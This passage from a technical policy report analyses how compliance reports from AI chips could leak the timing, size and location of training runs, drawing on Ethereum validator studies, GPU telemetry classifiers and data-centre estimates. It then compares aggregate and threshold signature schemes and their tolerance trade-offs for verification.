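A report that doesn't mention a location can still help to reveal one, first through its signing key. If a chip signs with the same key for months, the observer can link all its reports into one history, which the method for finding members requires. The observer can also use the key to connect that history to other information about the chip, such as a customs record or an old inspection result. If the observer can locate a few hundred of the run's chips this way, the other clues may help locate the rest.

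This knowledge goes out of date slowly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator would replace about 18 of the run's 16,000 chips in 90 days.

A scheme that identified chips in its reports by hardware fingerprints instead of keys would link each chip to its reports permanently, because the owner could not change the fingerprint. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by small peculiarities of its hardware, since an attacker with physical access might extract a key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed how long each part of a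 GPU takes to reach memory, and found that the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. They could tell their GPUs apart perfectly, but those GPUs were different models, and they rely on earlier work for telling apart two of the same model.

The second clue is the path the reports take. Reports from one building usually leave through the same few internet addresses, which an observer can often trace to a network operator and a region. Even when the addresses are hidden, arrival times may reveal which chips share a site. If a site sends its chips' reports in batches, reports from the same batch arrive together, and a site that loses its connection for an hour delivers its whole backlog at once. After some weeks, an observer could use arrival times alone to sort much of the fleet into sites, without knowing where the sites are.

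Sorting by site also makes small runs easier to see, because the observer only has to pick them out from one site's background, not the whole fleet's. At a site of 20,000 chips where faults affect racks of 72 at a time, a run of about 600 chips would exceed five standard deviations of that background.

Delay measurements can show roughly where a group of chips is. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so if a server gets a chip's reply *t* milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. Each server whose position is known, called a landmark, therefore gives a circle that must contain the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine the circles from several landmarks into one region.

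Alpay and Alpay measured how small the region can be. Using 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, they placed a rented Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. They placed an older V100, which had no probe that close, within 270 km. In an earlier attempt, 30 landmarks responded, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which did not rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods in general.

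Whether 44 km is enough depends on how many large data centres are nearby. In a region with only one, it identifies the building. In Northern Virginia it would leave many candidates, although the observer could rule out any too small to hold 16,000 chips.

A prover has some ways to hide a site. The host can always delay a reply, so a short delay proves that the chip is near, but a long one doesn't prove that it is far away. The host could also pass the challenge to a machine elsewhere, which answers in its place (Alpay and Alpay). Avellar and Grunewald add that private fibre lines can make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is, and that an attacker could take over the landmark itself. These tricks are risky for a prover who only wants privacy, because an agreement that requires location checks would presumably treat them as cheating.

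Scher and Thiergart expect a developer trying to evade a ban on large runs to spread the work over many data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips in each. If the chips still worked in step, each site's share would stand out from the whole fleet's background by about 18 standard deviations, and the shared restarts would link the sites to one another.

### Longer intervals, missing reports and awkward starts

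So far we have assumed that the observer receives every report, that chips report hourly, and that the run starts all at once. Changing the reporting interval affects the result most. If each report shows only whether the chip's status has changed since the last one, a longer interval lets more background changes accumulate. At a background rate of 1% per hour, 21% of chips change status in a day and 82% in a week.

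| Interval | Start stands out by (independent chips) | Start stands out by (racks of 72) | Time until fewer than 0.1 false members remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 503 standard deviations | 59 | About 6 hours |
| Daily | 97 | 11 | 9 days |
| Weekly | 24 | 2.8 | 67 weeks |

Daily reports would only delay the observer's inference, while weekly reports would nearly prevent it. If background faults hit whole racks, the observer could no longer distinguish the run's start from an unusual week, and by the end of a 90-day run about 5,900 chips outside the run would still match those in it. Weekly reports would also slow the verifier's detection of violations, because a chip that broke the rules on a Monday might not have to report it until the following Sunday.

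Hiding reports from the observer works much less well. The excess, measured in standard deviations, shrinks only with the square root of the share of reports that the observer sees. An observer who received reports from a random 1% of the fleet, or 1,000 chips, would normally see 10 changes an hour and about 168 when the run began, an excess of 50 standard deviations. The size estimate would be uncertain by about 7%. The sample must be random, and the observer must know the size of the fleet. An eavesdropper on one site's connection would learn only about that site.

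A chip in a run that stops every few hours changes status in about 30% of hours, compared with 1% for an ordinary chip. By the delay formula above, CuSum would detect this difference from one chip's reports in under a day, at a rate of one false alarm a century, although it couldn't tell a training run from a server that keeps crashing. Halme and Koivunen describe strategies for an observer who can follow only a few streams at a time. A simple one is to watch a stream until its score reaches the threshold or falls back to zero, and to move on to the next stream if it falls to zero.

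The prover could also start the run gradually. With rack-wide faults, a start spread over 12 hours would add about 1,330 changes an hour, just under the five-standard-deviation threshold. But the observer can add up the changes over many hours, so to stay under the threshold for the whole period, the prover would have to spread the start over about six days. Each chip would wait three days on average, wasting 1.2 million chip-hours, or about $2.3 million at the $2 rental price assumed earlier, unless the chips had other work in the meantime. Halme and Koivunen note that summing the separate CuSum scores works well when the streams do not all change at once, so a slow start would hide the run less well than it seems to.

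A slow start would hide the run only until its first failure, when all 16,000 chips would restart together. To keep it hidden, the prover would also have to stagger every restart, but it can't spend six days on each one when the run stops every few hours.

Two runs that start in the same hour would mislead the observer for longer. If a second run of 10,000 chips began alongside the first, the observer would infer a single run of 26,000 chips from the excess and overestimate the larger run's operations by 60%. The observer could usually tell the two apart within a day, because each fails at its own times. If failures are proportional to size, both would restart in the same hour only about 6% of the time. The observer would keep seeing one run if something kept stopping both together, such as a shared power supply or an operator who restarts every job in the building after nightly maintenance.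 The observer would still know how much computing the prover was devoting to training, but not that it was going into two models.

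## Evidence from comparable systems

The calculations so far use invented inputs. The closest real evidence comes from Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants sign messages every few minutes; from experiments in detecting AI training from a GPU's power use and temperature; and from analysts who estimate the capacity of data centres without the owners' help.

### Locating Ethereum's validators

Ethereum is a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Its participants, called validators, each deposit at least 32 ether, the ledger's currency, which they can lose for misbehaving. In 2024 there were over a million validators, and each had to sign a vote on the state of the ledger once every 6.4 minutes. Ethereum calls these votes attestations, but they are unrelated to the hardware attestation described earlier. They resemble chip compliance reports because a large population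 signs short messages on a fixed schedule under long-lasting keys, and anyone can see who failed to sign.

A vote's key identifies the validator but not the computer that runs it. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues, 2024) showed how to find the computer. To limit traffic, Ethereum spreads the votes over 64 channels, and a validator's votes go to different channels over time. Each computer normally relays other validators' votes in only two channels, so if it sends a vote in any of the other 62, the vote probably came from one of its own validators. A single vote is weak evidence, because computers sometimes join an extra channel for a few minutes. Over many votes the pattern becomes clear, because a computer sends its own validators' votes in all the channels and other validators' votes almost entirely in its usual two.

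The researchers ran four listening computers for three days in May 2024. They attributed a validator to a computer only if it met several conditions. For a computer with the usual two channels, at least 87% of the validator's votes had to arrive outside those channels, and the researchers had to receive at least a tenth of the votes they expected. They stayed connected for more than 3.4 hours to 4,372 computers, about half of those that outsiders could reach. They found validators on 52% of the 4,372 and located 161,057 validators, more than 15% of the network's validators. Each listening computer cost roughly $100 a day, for a total of about $1,200.

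The researchers then used each computer's internet address to find its country and network operator. About 90% of the validators they located ran in cloud data centres, and one computer hosted 19,390 of them. In five cases, validators belonging to two different staking pools (services that run validators with customers' money) shared a machine, so pools that seemed independent could fail together. That connection can be seen only by compiling many votes, as in the American classification rule.

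Heimbach and colleagues had no list of true locations, so they checked their results for signs of error. When two or more listening computers found validators at the same address, the sets they found were identical 96% of the time. On 94% of the computers hosting validators, the validators seemed to have a common owner, judging by public labels, payment addresses and consecutive identity numbers. That figure is slightly inflated because 27% of these computers had only one validator and passed automatically.

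The ownership check also exposed a large error. The method initially located 252,895 validators, but 17 computers held large sets of validators with mixed owners, the largest containing 84,165. Heimbach and colleagues concluded that these computers probably belonged to services that forward votes for many customers. Removing their validators cut the total by 36%. An observer of chip reports could make the same mistake if a data centre sent several customers' reports through one gateway, and would need to know something about who owns which chips to notice it.

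If each chip reports directly to the verifier, the verifier sees the sender's internet address and doesn't need the method used on Ethereum. The Ethereum result matters more for schemes that pass reports through other machines to hide where they came from. It shows that an observer who listens for long enough can separate a machine's own messages from the ones it forwards if the machine treats the two differently. The method failed on the 0.7% of computers that relayed votes in all 64 channels, which took extra traffic but kept their own votes from standing out.

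Reporting less often would not protect the chips for long. The 3.4-hour minimum connection was long enough for the listeners to receive roughly 32 votes from each validator. A chip that reports hourly sends 32 reports in 32 hours, and a training run lasts for months. Eavesdropping would be harder than on Ethereum, though, because anyone can join Ethereum's network and receive votes, while chip reports would presumably travel to the verifier over an encrypted connection.

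The study also found that operators prefer round numbers. Among computers with more than 100 validators, counts clustered at 250, 500 and 1,000, for example. AI developers similarly prefer powers of two, such as Meta's 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3 and its later replicas of 8,192. An observer who estimated a run at 16,300 chips, give or take 250, could reasonably guess 16,384.

Since the study, Ethereum's Pectra upgrade of May 2025 raised the maximum stake per validator from 32 to 2,048 ether, so an operator can merge up to 64 validators into one. Heimbach and colleagues expected this to reduce the number of votes considerably. Merging makes it harder to count validators, but the remaining votes still come from the same computers. Ethereum also merges the signatures on votes, as the next section explains, but the researchers observed individual votes before the network merged their signatures.

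### Validators that fail together

Heimbach and colleagues show that an observer can link signed messages to machines. They don't test whether machines with something in common change status together, which is the basis for estimating the size of a training run. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, looked for this effect in missed votes.

Buterin (2024), in *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, combined voting records with public lists of which operator runs which validators. He counted the cases in which two validators with the same operator were due to vote in the same 12-second slot and both failed, and compared the count with the number expected by chance.

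Buterin separated new failures, where the validator had voted correctly in the previous round, from continuing ones. A new failure is Ethereum's nearest equivalent to a chip's status change. He estimated the effect of chance in three ways, because no single method is clearly right. The table gives the ratio of actual to expected joint failures, for votes that never entered the ledger.

| How Buterin estimated chance | New failures | Continuing failures |
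|---|---|---|
| From the failure rate of other validators in the same slot | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| From the average failure rate of all validators | 16.5 | 1.7 |
| By replacing each validator with a random one that fails about as often | 1.8 | 1.07 |

The last row is the most convincing. An operator with poor equipment has many failures, and some of them will coincide even if they are unrelated. Comparing each validator with an equally unreliable one removes most of that effect. New failures at the same operator still coincided 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, while continuing failures coincided only 7% more often than expected. Buterin called the research preliminary and asked others to replicate it.

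In *Analysis on ‘‘Correlated Attestation Penalties’’* (2024), Toni Wahrstätter, another Ethereum researcher, used about 9.3 billion votes from 40 days in February and March 2024 to simulate a rule that Buterin had proposed. Under this rule, a missed vote costs more if many other validators miss theirs in the same slot. Large operators would have paid more in penalties, and people running a few validators at home would have paid less, which suggests that large operators' validators tend to fail together. The effect was modest, and a commenter on the post called it negligible. In Buterin's own simulation, small operators' penalties fell only from about 1.4 times those of large operators to about 1.3 times.

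The discussion below Wahrstätter's post shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a joint failure. Lido, a staking pool whose validators belong to many separate operators, was among those the rule would have hit hardest. Wahrstätter thought the cause might be a few of its operators that each ran many validators. When he compared validators by software, those running a program called Lodestar did worse, but he noted that one large operator losing its network connection would produce the same result even if the software worked perfectly. An observer of chip reports would have the same difficulty separating the effects of a shared job from those of a shared owner, building or firmware version.

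These figures are weak evidence of how strongly the chips in a training run would change together. Validators don't wait for one another as the chips in a synchronous run do, so one can fail while the others continue. Joint changes in a run should therefore exceed chance by a factor of far more than 1.8, provided restarts show up in the reports.

Buterin's result is more useful as a measurement of background faults. It confirms that machines fail together just because they share an operator, even without a joint job. The more cautious version of the earlier calculation, in which background faults hit whole racks of 72 chips, is therefore more realistic than the version in which chips fail independently. Buterin and Wahrstätter also started from known owners and looked for joint failures, while an observer of chips would have to infer an unknown group from joint failures.

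Ethereum may eventually make part of this calculation itself. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), which Buterin co-wrote and which is still a draft, formally proposes the new penalty. In its current version, the penalty for an offline validator grows with the amount by which the stake offline at that moment exceeds the recent average. An observer who subtracts the usual 1,000 status changes from an hour's total is doing much the same thing, and neither calculation requires information about who owns what.

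### Recognising training from a GPU's readings

The Ethereum studies concern messages unrelated to AI. The best evidence for the link between a chip's behaviour and its workload comes from telemetry, the readings that a GPU's sensors and counters produce while it runs.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. There were 867 training jobs and 352 inference jobs, and the other 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and sitting idle. The researchers recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. They then trained a classifier to label each 30-second stretch as training or not.

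The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on jobs it had not seen before. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second stretches. To test unfamiliar hardware, the researchers left out each of the nine GPU models in turn from the classifier's training data and tested on it. Accuracy on undisguised work was 100% for eight of the models and above 99% for the B200. Disguised workloads lowered the accuracy.

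Training on several GPUs was easier to recognise than training on one. In servers with up to eight GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of multi-GPU training. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between the chips. The result is encouraging for a verifier, because leading developers train their models on many chips.

If every chip in the invented fleet of 100,000 ran this classifier during the training run and reported the result, about 15,800 of the run's 16,000 chips would be correctly flagged, and about 2,600 of the other 84,000 would be wrongly flagged. An observer who knew both error rates could correct for them and recover the figure of 16,000. But if the true false-positive rate were 4.06% and the observer assumed 3.06%, the corrected estimate would be too high by nearly 900 chips. That error is small for a run of 16,000 chips, but it is almost as large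 as the 1,070 chips that could reach the EU threshold in nine months.

The false-positive rate could easily differ in a real fleet because it depends on the mixture of work. Rahman and Tajdari chose their mixture to test the classifier, so most of their jobs were training. If the classifier misjudges a particular inference program, it will probably do so on every chip that runs the program, for as long as it runs. An observer might then mistake several thousand chips serving a chatbot for a training run.

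The experiments used about 117 GPU-hours in all, or five minutes of GPU time per job, while the invented run uses 34.6 million GPU-hours. The largest server had eight GPUs, so the experiments did not show how readings vary across thousands of chips, or during the failures and restarts that interrupt a long run. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier, larger-scale study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips, so a verifier would need new data for a fleet of Chinese processors.

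How far the result applies to compliance reports depends on what the reports contain. If they give only a pass or a fail, an observer doesn't have the readings needed to classify the workload. But if they included a workload class such as "training", which a guarantee processor could assign with a similar classifier, an observer could see when a run started without looking for new keys or missing reports.

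Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy because it does not access the model's parameters, its training data or the settings of the training program. This protects the model, but anyone who received the method's readings from a whole fleet of chips could see a training run directly. The same is true of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which already collects several of the same readings.

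The classifier also depends on authentic readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that today's GPUs can't guarantee them. Even Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-evident log of its use, and someone who controls the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and make their result conditional on hardware that protects and signs the readings. The weakness harms the verifier more than the observer, because a prover who obeys the rules has no reason to forge the readings, and authentic readings reveal a run.

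Monfared and colleagues look for signs of activity that don't depend on the GPU's own counters. A remote computer sends the GPU a puzzle that requires a known amount of calculation or memory, and measures how long the answer takes. The time changes if the GPU is busy with other work. The researchers present this as a rough indicator, not proof. Compliance schemes might also leak information this way, though nobody seems to have tested one for it. If a scheme makes the AI chip itself calculate an answer to each check, the response times might show which chips are busy, regardless of the verdicts.

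### What outsiders know without any reports

A leak matters less if rivals can already get the information elsewhere. Anyone can look up the locations and approximate capacity of many of the world's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI listed 99 of them at the end of November 2026, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch estimates that it has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s.

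Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch gets these numbers. Researchers find a site through news reports, planning documents or satellite images. AI data centres are easy to recognise from above because they need large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, then use a statistical model of commercial cooling products to estimate how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so this gives the power available to them. To get the number of chips, the researchers divide that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. Where Epoch doesn't know the chip type, it infers it from estimates of which chips the company owned at the time.

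Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch had adjusted the model using some of that data, so the comparison may overstate the model's accuracy. More broadly, Epoch estimates that its power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Larger errors do occur. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because its researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

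These methods are better at finding buildings than at showing what happens inside them. By Epoch AI's conversion factors, a training run on 16,000 H100s would need about 20 megawatts, less than 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch says AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. At Colossus 2, the difference between 60% and 80% is about 250 megawatts, more than twelve times what the run would need. An outsider who knew only the site's capacity could not tell whether the run was there.

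Satellite images give some evidence of when a training run started, because they show when workers finish a roof or install cooling units. The run can't begin before the building is ready. For a run that needs a whole new site, this might narrow the start to a period of months, whereas a chip report would narrow it to an hour.

Epoch notes that even with perfect information about a building, it may not know who uses the building or how much of it they use. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, often under secret contracts. Epoch therefore also estimates each developer's total from company disclosures, financial filings and its own research on data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.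 The width of that interval is about 58 times the size of the invented run.

An analyst can't infer the size of a developer's training runs from its total computing power either. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch has also argued that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's research spending on computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If Epoch is right, an analyst who took the higher spending as a sign of a larger final run would have been wrong.

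Estimates for single runs are scarcer, especially for recent models whose developers publish few details. Epoch AI counts only models whose training computation it can estimate. The first it estimated at more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It doesn't appear to have published an estimate for any closed model released in 2026, though individual commentators have posted rough guesses for some online. The public therefore has no reliable figure for the newest and largest runs, which interest a rival most.

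Chip compliance reports would therefore add the most information about a run's start date and size. They would add less about its location, at least in the United States, where a rival already has a list of the likely sites. The list doesn't show which site holds a particular run, but it would make even rough location data from the reports more useful. Delay measurements alone would leave many candidates in Virginia, for example, whereas Epoch lists only seven AI data centres there. However, the list misses smaller sites and most that opened before 2024, so a run of 16,000 chips could easily be in a building that isn't on it.

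Public knowledge is much thinner outside the United States. Epoch estimated in November that its list covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 78%. Globaia's *The Build-out* covered 86 sites in September but only three in China, which it attributes to the limits of open sources rather than a lack of Chinese data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a detailed November report on a Chinese site, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

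Governments and companies may know more than the public. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, mentions that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a satellite-based model of data centres to private clients. American intelligence agencies presumably have even better images. But if these agencies know as little as the public does about the smaller Chinese sites, an agreement under which both countries' chips sent compliance reports would reveal more about China than about the United States, because the United States would learn about sites as well as runs, while China would learn mostly about runs.

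## Joint signatures: one signature for many chips

The observer's calculations so far rely on a separate report from every chip. A joint signature replaces those reports with one signature that covers many chips. The two main kinds are aggregate and threshold signatures. In an aggregate signature, each chip signs with its own key, a machine called the combiner merges the results, and the merged signature comes with a list of the chips that signed. In a threshold signature, the chips hold shares of a common key, and any large enough group of them can sign together. A threshold signature can omit the list, but the verifier then has to accept that some chips are missing without knowing which.

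### Adding signatures together

The usual way to aggregate signatures is the BLS scheme, named after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, which uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points or multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. All parties agree on a fixed point *P* and a function *H* that turns any message into a point. They also use a pairing *e*, an operation on two points that satisfies *e*(*aU*, *bV*) = *e*(*U*, *V*)^(*ab*).

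If a chip's private key is the number *x*, then:

- its public key is *X* = *x* · *P*
- its signature on a message *m* is *S* = *x* · *H*(*m*)
- anyone can check the signature by testing whether *e*(*H*(*m*), *X*) = *e*(*S*, *P*)

Both sides of the test equal *e*(*H*(*m*), *P*)^*x*, so the verifier can compare them without knowing *x*.

If 100,000 chips sign the same message, the combiner adds their signatures to get a single point, *S* = *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … The verifier adds the chips' public keys in the same way and runs the same test once. It works because the sum of the signatures is what a single chip would produce if its private key were *x*₁ + *x*₂ + …

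*BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) specifies the scheme in an unfinished draft for the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the body that sets internet standards. In the version it recommends for combining signatures, a public key takes 48 bytes and a signature takes 96, however many chips signed.

The scheme is open to a well-known attack. Suppose a dishonest prover wants a joint signature that appears to include a chip with public key *X*, although that chip is doing forbidden work. The prover registers a second key, *a* · *P* − *X*. The two keys add up to *a* · *P*, and the prover knows *a*, so it can sign for both chips on its own. Boneh and colleagues describe several defences. When all the chips sign the same message, the suitable one is to make each signer prove, when it registers, that it knows the private key behind its public key. They warn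 that without this proof the fast check gives no protection against forged joint signatures.

Aggregation would save the hypothetical fleet little time or storage. By the draft's figures, a laptop can check an ordinary ECDSA signature in 79 microseconds, so it could check 100,000 separate reports in about eight seconds, and the signatures would take up 6.4 megabytes. A verifier could easily handle that every hour. Hiding information is a better reason to merge the reports.

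### The list of signers

Merging the signatures hides from the verifier when each chip's report arrived and which route it took. All the chips also have to sign the same message, such as "pass, rules version 4, 14:00 to 15:00", so a report can't carry a session identifier, a counter or a workload class that differs from chip to chip. (BLS can merge signatures on different messages, but then the verifier has to see each message.)

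The verifier needs a list of which chips signed so that it can add up their public keys. The simplest list has one bit per chip, 1 for signed and 0 for missing, which takes 12.5 kilobytes for the invented fleet of 100,000 chips. Ethereum combines its validators' votes this way and attaches such a list, which let Buterin count missed votes from the public ledger.

The list shows which chips did not sign. If a stoppage keeps all 16,000 of the run's chips from signing for an hour, that hour's list has 16,000 extra zeros. Two such hours would identify the run almost exactly, as they would with separate reports.

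Shorter stoppages are easier to hide with a joint signature than with separate reports. If every chip signs early in the hour, and a chip that misses its turn tries again later, a ten-minute restart leaves no gap. The observer would then have to wait for a long outage, such as a cooling failure or an evening of maintenance, and a 90-day run might well have two of these.

Researchers have built a joint signature for checking devices, though not for AI chips. *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme for large networks of small connected devices such as sensors. Devices with approved software all sign the same default message. A device with any other software signs a description of what it is running, and the final report lists these exceptions. To check the report, the verifier starts with the sum of all the devices' keys and subtracts those of the exceptions and absent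 devices, which is quicker than adding up the keys of the remaining devices.

Applied to AI chips, this design could reveal a training run even to an eavesdropper who can't decrypt the report. Ambrosin and colleagues give the length of a report as 32 bytes, plus 32 for each exceptional device and 20 for each distinct exceptional message. If "idle" were the default and 16,000 chips signed "training" instead, the report would grow from 32 bytes to about half a megabyte. Ambrosin and colleagues rely on encrypted channels for privacy, but these don't hide a message's length unless the sender pads it.

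Shortening the list doesn't help either, because the shorter version contains the same information. Boneh and Komlo point out in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022) that a signature from which someone can recover the *t* signers out of *n* must be at least log₂(*n* choose *t*) bits long. With 1,000 chips missing from the invented fleet, that is about 8,000 bits, a twelfth of the full list.

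### Signing with shares of one key

A threshold signature avoids the list by giving the whole fleet a single public key. Its private key is a secret number *s* that no chip holds. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a random polynomial

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₍ₜ₋₁₎*x*^(*t*−1)

and gives chip number *i* the value *s*ᵢ = *f*(*i*). Any *t* points on the curve determine the polynomial, just as two points determine a straight line, and so determine *f*(0), which is *s*. Fewer than *t* points reveal nothing about *s*. Given a set of *t* chips, the secret is a weighted sum of their shares, *s* = Σ *λ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, where the weight *λ*ᵢ is the product of *j* / (*j* − *i*) over all the other chips *j* in the set.

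The chips can apply the weights to signatures instead of shares, so nobody ever assembles the key. In the BLS version, chip *i* sends *s*ᵢ · *H*(*m*). The combiner takes the weighted sum of *t* of these, which equals *s* · *H*(*m*), the ordinary BLS signature under the fleet's key.

This signature is the same string of bytes whichever *t* chips made it. If 95,000 of the 100,000 chips must sign, and at least that many sign every hour, the verifier receives the same thing whether the other 5,000 are broken, restarting or switched off. As long as the combiner sends the signature at a fixed minute, the stream meets the no-leak condition.

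The best-documented threshold scheme works differently. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, published it as RFC 9591. People often treat RFCs as standards, but this one states that it is not. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which many existing systems can already check. The fleet's public key is *K* = *s* · *G*, for a fixed point *G*. A signature is a pair (*R*, *z*), and it is valid if

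*z* · *G* = *R* + *c* · *K*

where *c* is a hash of *R*, *K* and the message. Signing takes two rounds:

1. Each chip picks two one-time secret numbers, *d*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ, and sends the combiner the matching points *d*ᵢ · *G* and *e*ᵢ · *G*.
2. The combiner sends every chip the message and the full list of these points. Each chip uses the list to compute *R*, *c*, its weight *λ*ᵢ and a number *ρ*ᵢ that ties its answer to this particular list. It returns *z*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ*ρ*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*c*, and the combiner adds up the answers to get *z*.

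FROST would be a poor fit for a fleet of this size. Each chip would download a list with a 96-byte entry for every signer. With 95,000 signers, that is about 9 megabytes per chip, or 870 gigabytes across the fleet, to make one 64-byte signature. FROST also fails if any chosen signer drops out between the rounds. Suppose the rounds take ten seconds and chips go silent at the usual 1% an hour. If the chips fail independently, the chance that all 95,000 finish is only about 7%. If they fail in whole racks of 72, the chance rises to 96%, but a restart of the run in those ten seconds would still ruin the attempt. The BLS version needs only one message from each chip, and the combiner can ignore late messages.

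A joint signature that hides who signed can still leak information about a run if it reveals how many signed. *PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026) describes a single proof for a whole network of devices that hides their identities and reveals only how many passed. In the invented fleet, the count would normally be about 99,000. If a restart made a sixth of the run's chips miss their reports, the count would fall by about 2,600, ten times its usual variation even with rack-wide faults. An observer would learn when the run restarted and something about its size, but not which chips it uses. A threshold signature reveals only that at least *t* chips signed.

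### How many chips may be missing

The rule can't require every chip to sign. Suppose a healthy chip fails its check by mistake on one day in 10,000. The chance that all 100,000 chips pass on a given day is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about *e*^(−10). The fleet would pass on about one day in 22,000, or once in 60 years.

Mistakes of that kind require only a small tolerance, meaning the number of chips that may fail or stay silent while the fleet still passes. They would make ten chips wrongly fail on an average day, and almost never more than 30. But chips also go silent when they break or lose power, and a scheme that ignored this would fail nearly every hour. The table pessimistically counts the fleet's whole background rate as silence and assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, as estimated earlier.

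| Tolerance | What it allows for | Operations the missing chips could perform in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 chips | Mistaken verdicts only | 9 × 10^22 |
| 2,300 | Ordinary hourly gaps, including rack-wide faults | 7 × 10^24 |
| 5,000 | The same, plus a complete stop of a run of about 4,000 chips | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 17,000 | The same, plus a complete stop of the 16,000-chip run | 5 × 10^25 |

A tolerance of 5% therefore allows 5,000 chips to go unaccounted for. About 1,000 chips would be missing in a normal hour for innocent reasons, so the prover could secretly use about 4,000. Those could still perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

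The last row is the main difficulty. With a tolerance of 5,000, the fleet's signature could still be produced during a restart that silenced a sixth of the run's chips, but not during an hour in which all 16,000 were silent. To hide that hour, the agreement would have to tolerate about 17,000 missing chips, and a prover could then set aside nearly 16,000 for a forbidden run. A tolerance large enough to hide a lawful run can also hide an unlawful one of about the same size. Better cryptography can't change this, because the scheme is designed to make the two cases look identical to the verifier.

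A smaller tolerance makes it more likely that an honest prover's outage will block the signature. If a power cut stops 16,000 chips from signing, no signature arrives, and the verifier knows only that more than 5,000 chips are missing. It can't tell a power cut from a breach. With a signer list, it could at least see that the missing chips were all in one building and returned two hours later.

The list would also have exposed the cheat, because the same 4,000 chips would be missing every hour. A scheme could recover some of this by using a threshold signature every hour and an aggregate signature with a full list once a week. The earlier arithmetic suggests that weekly reports reveal little about when a run starts. Each chip's weekly signature would have to cover the whole week, because otherwise the prover could bring the missing chips back just to sign. The 4,000 chips could perform about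 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, in the week before the verifier noticed. The prover would have to explain every chip missing from a weekly list, which is probably the most an honest prover would accept.

### Signatures that can be traced later

Boneh and Komlo distinguish two existing kinds of threshold signature. A private signature hides both the signers and the threshold *t* from the public, while an accountable one identifies every signer. A BLS aggregate with a signer list is accountable in this sense if the verifier requires a minimum number of signers. Boneh and Komlo propose a third kind, called TAPS, which hides the same information from the public but lets the holder of a secret tracing key identify the signers.

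In the general construction, the chips first make an accountable signature. The combiner encrypts it so that only the tracing key can decrypt it, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are a valid signature by enough chips. The proof reveals nothing else about the contents. The combiner also signs the encrypted signature and the proof. If the verifier later suspects a breach, the holder of the tracing key decrypts the signature for the hour in question.

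This would allow a larger tolerance. The prover could still leave out 4,000 chips, but an inspector might then open a month of signatures and find the same 4,000 missing from all of them.

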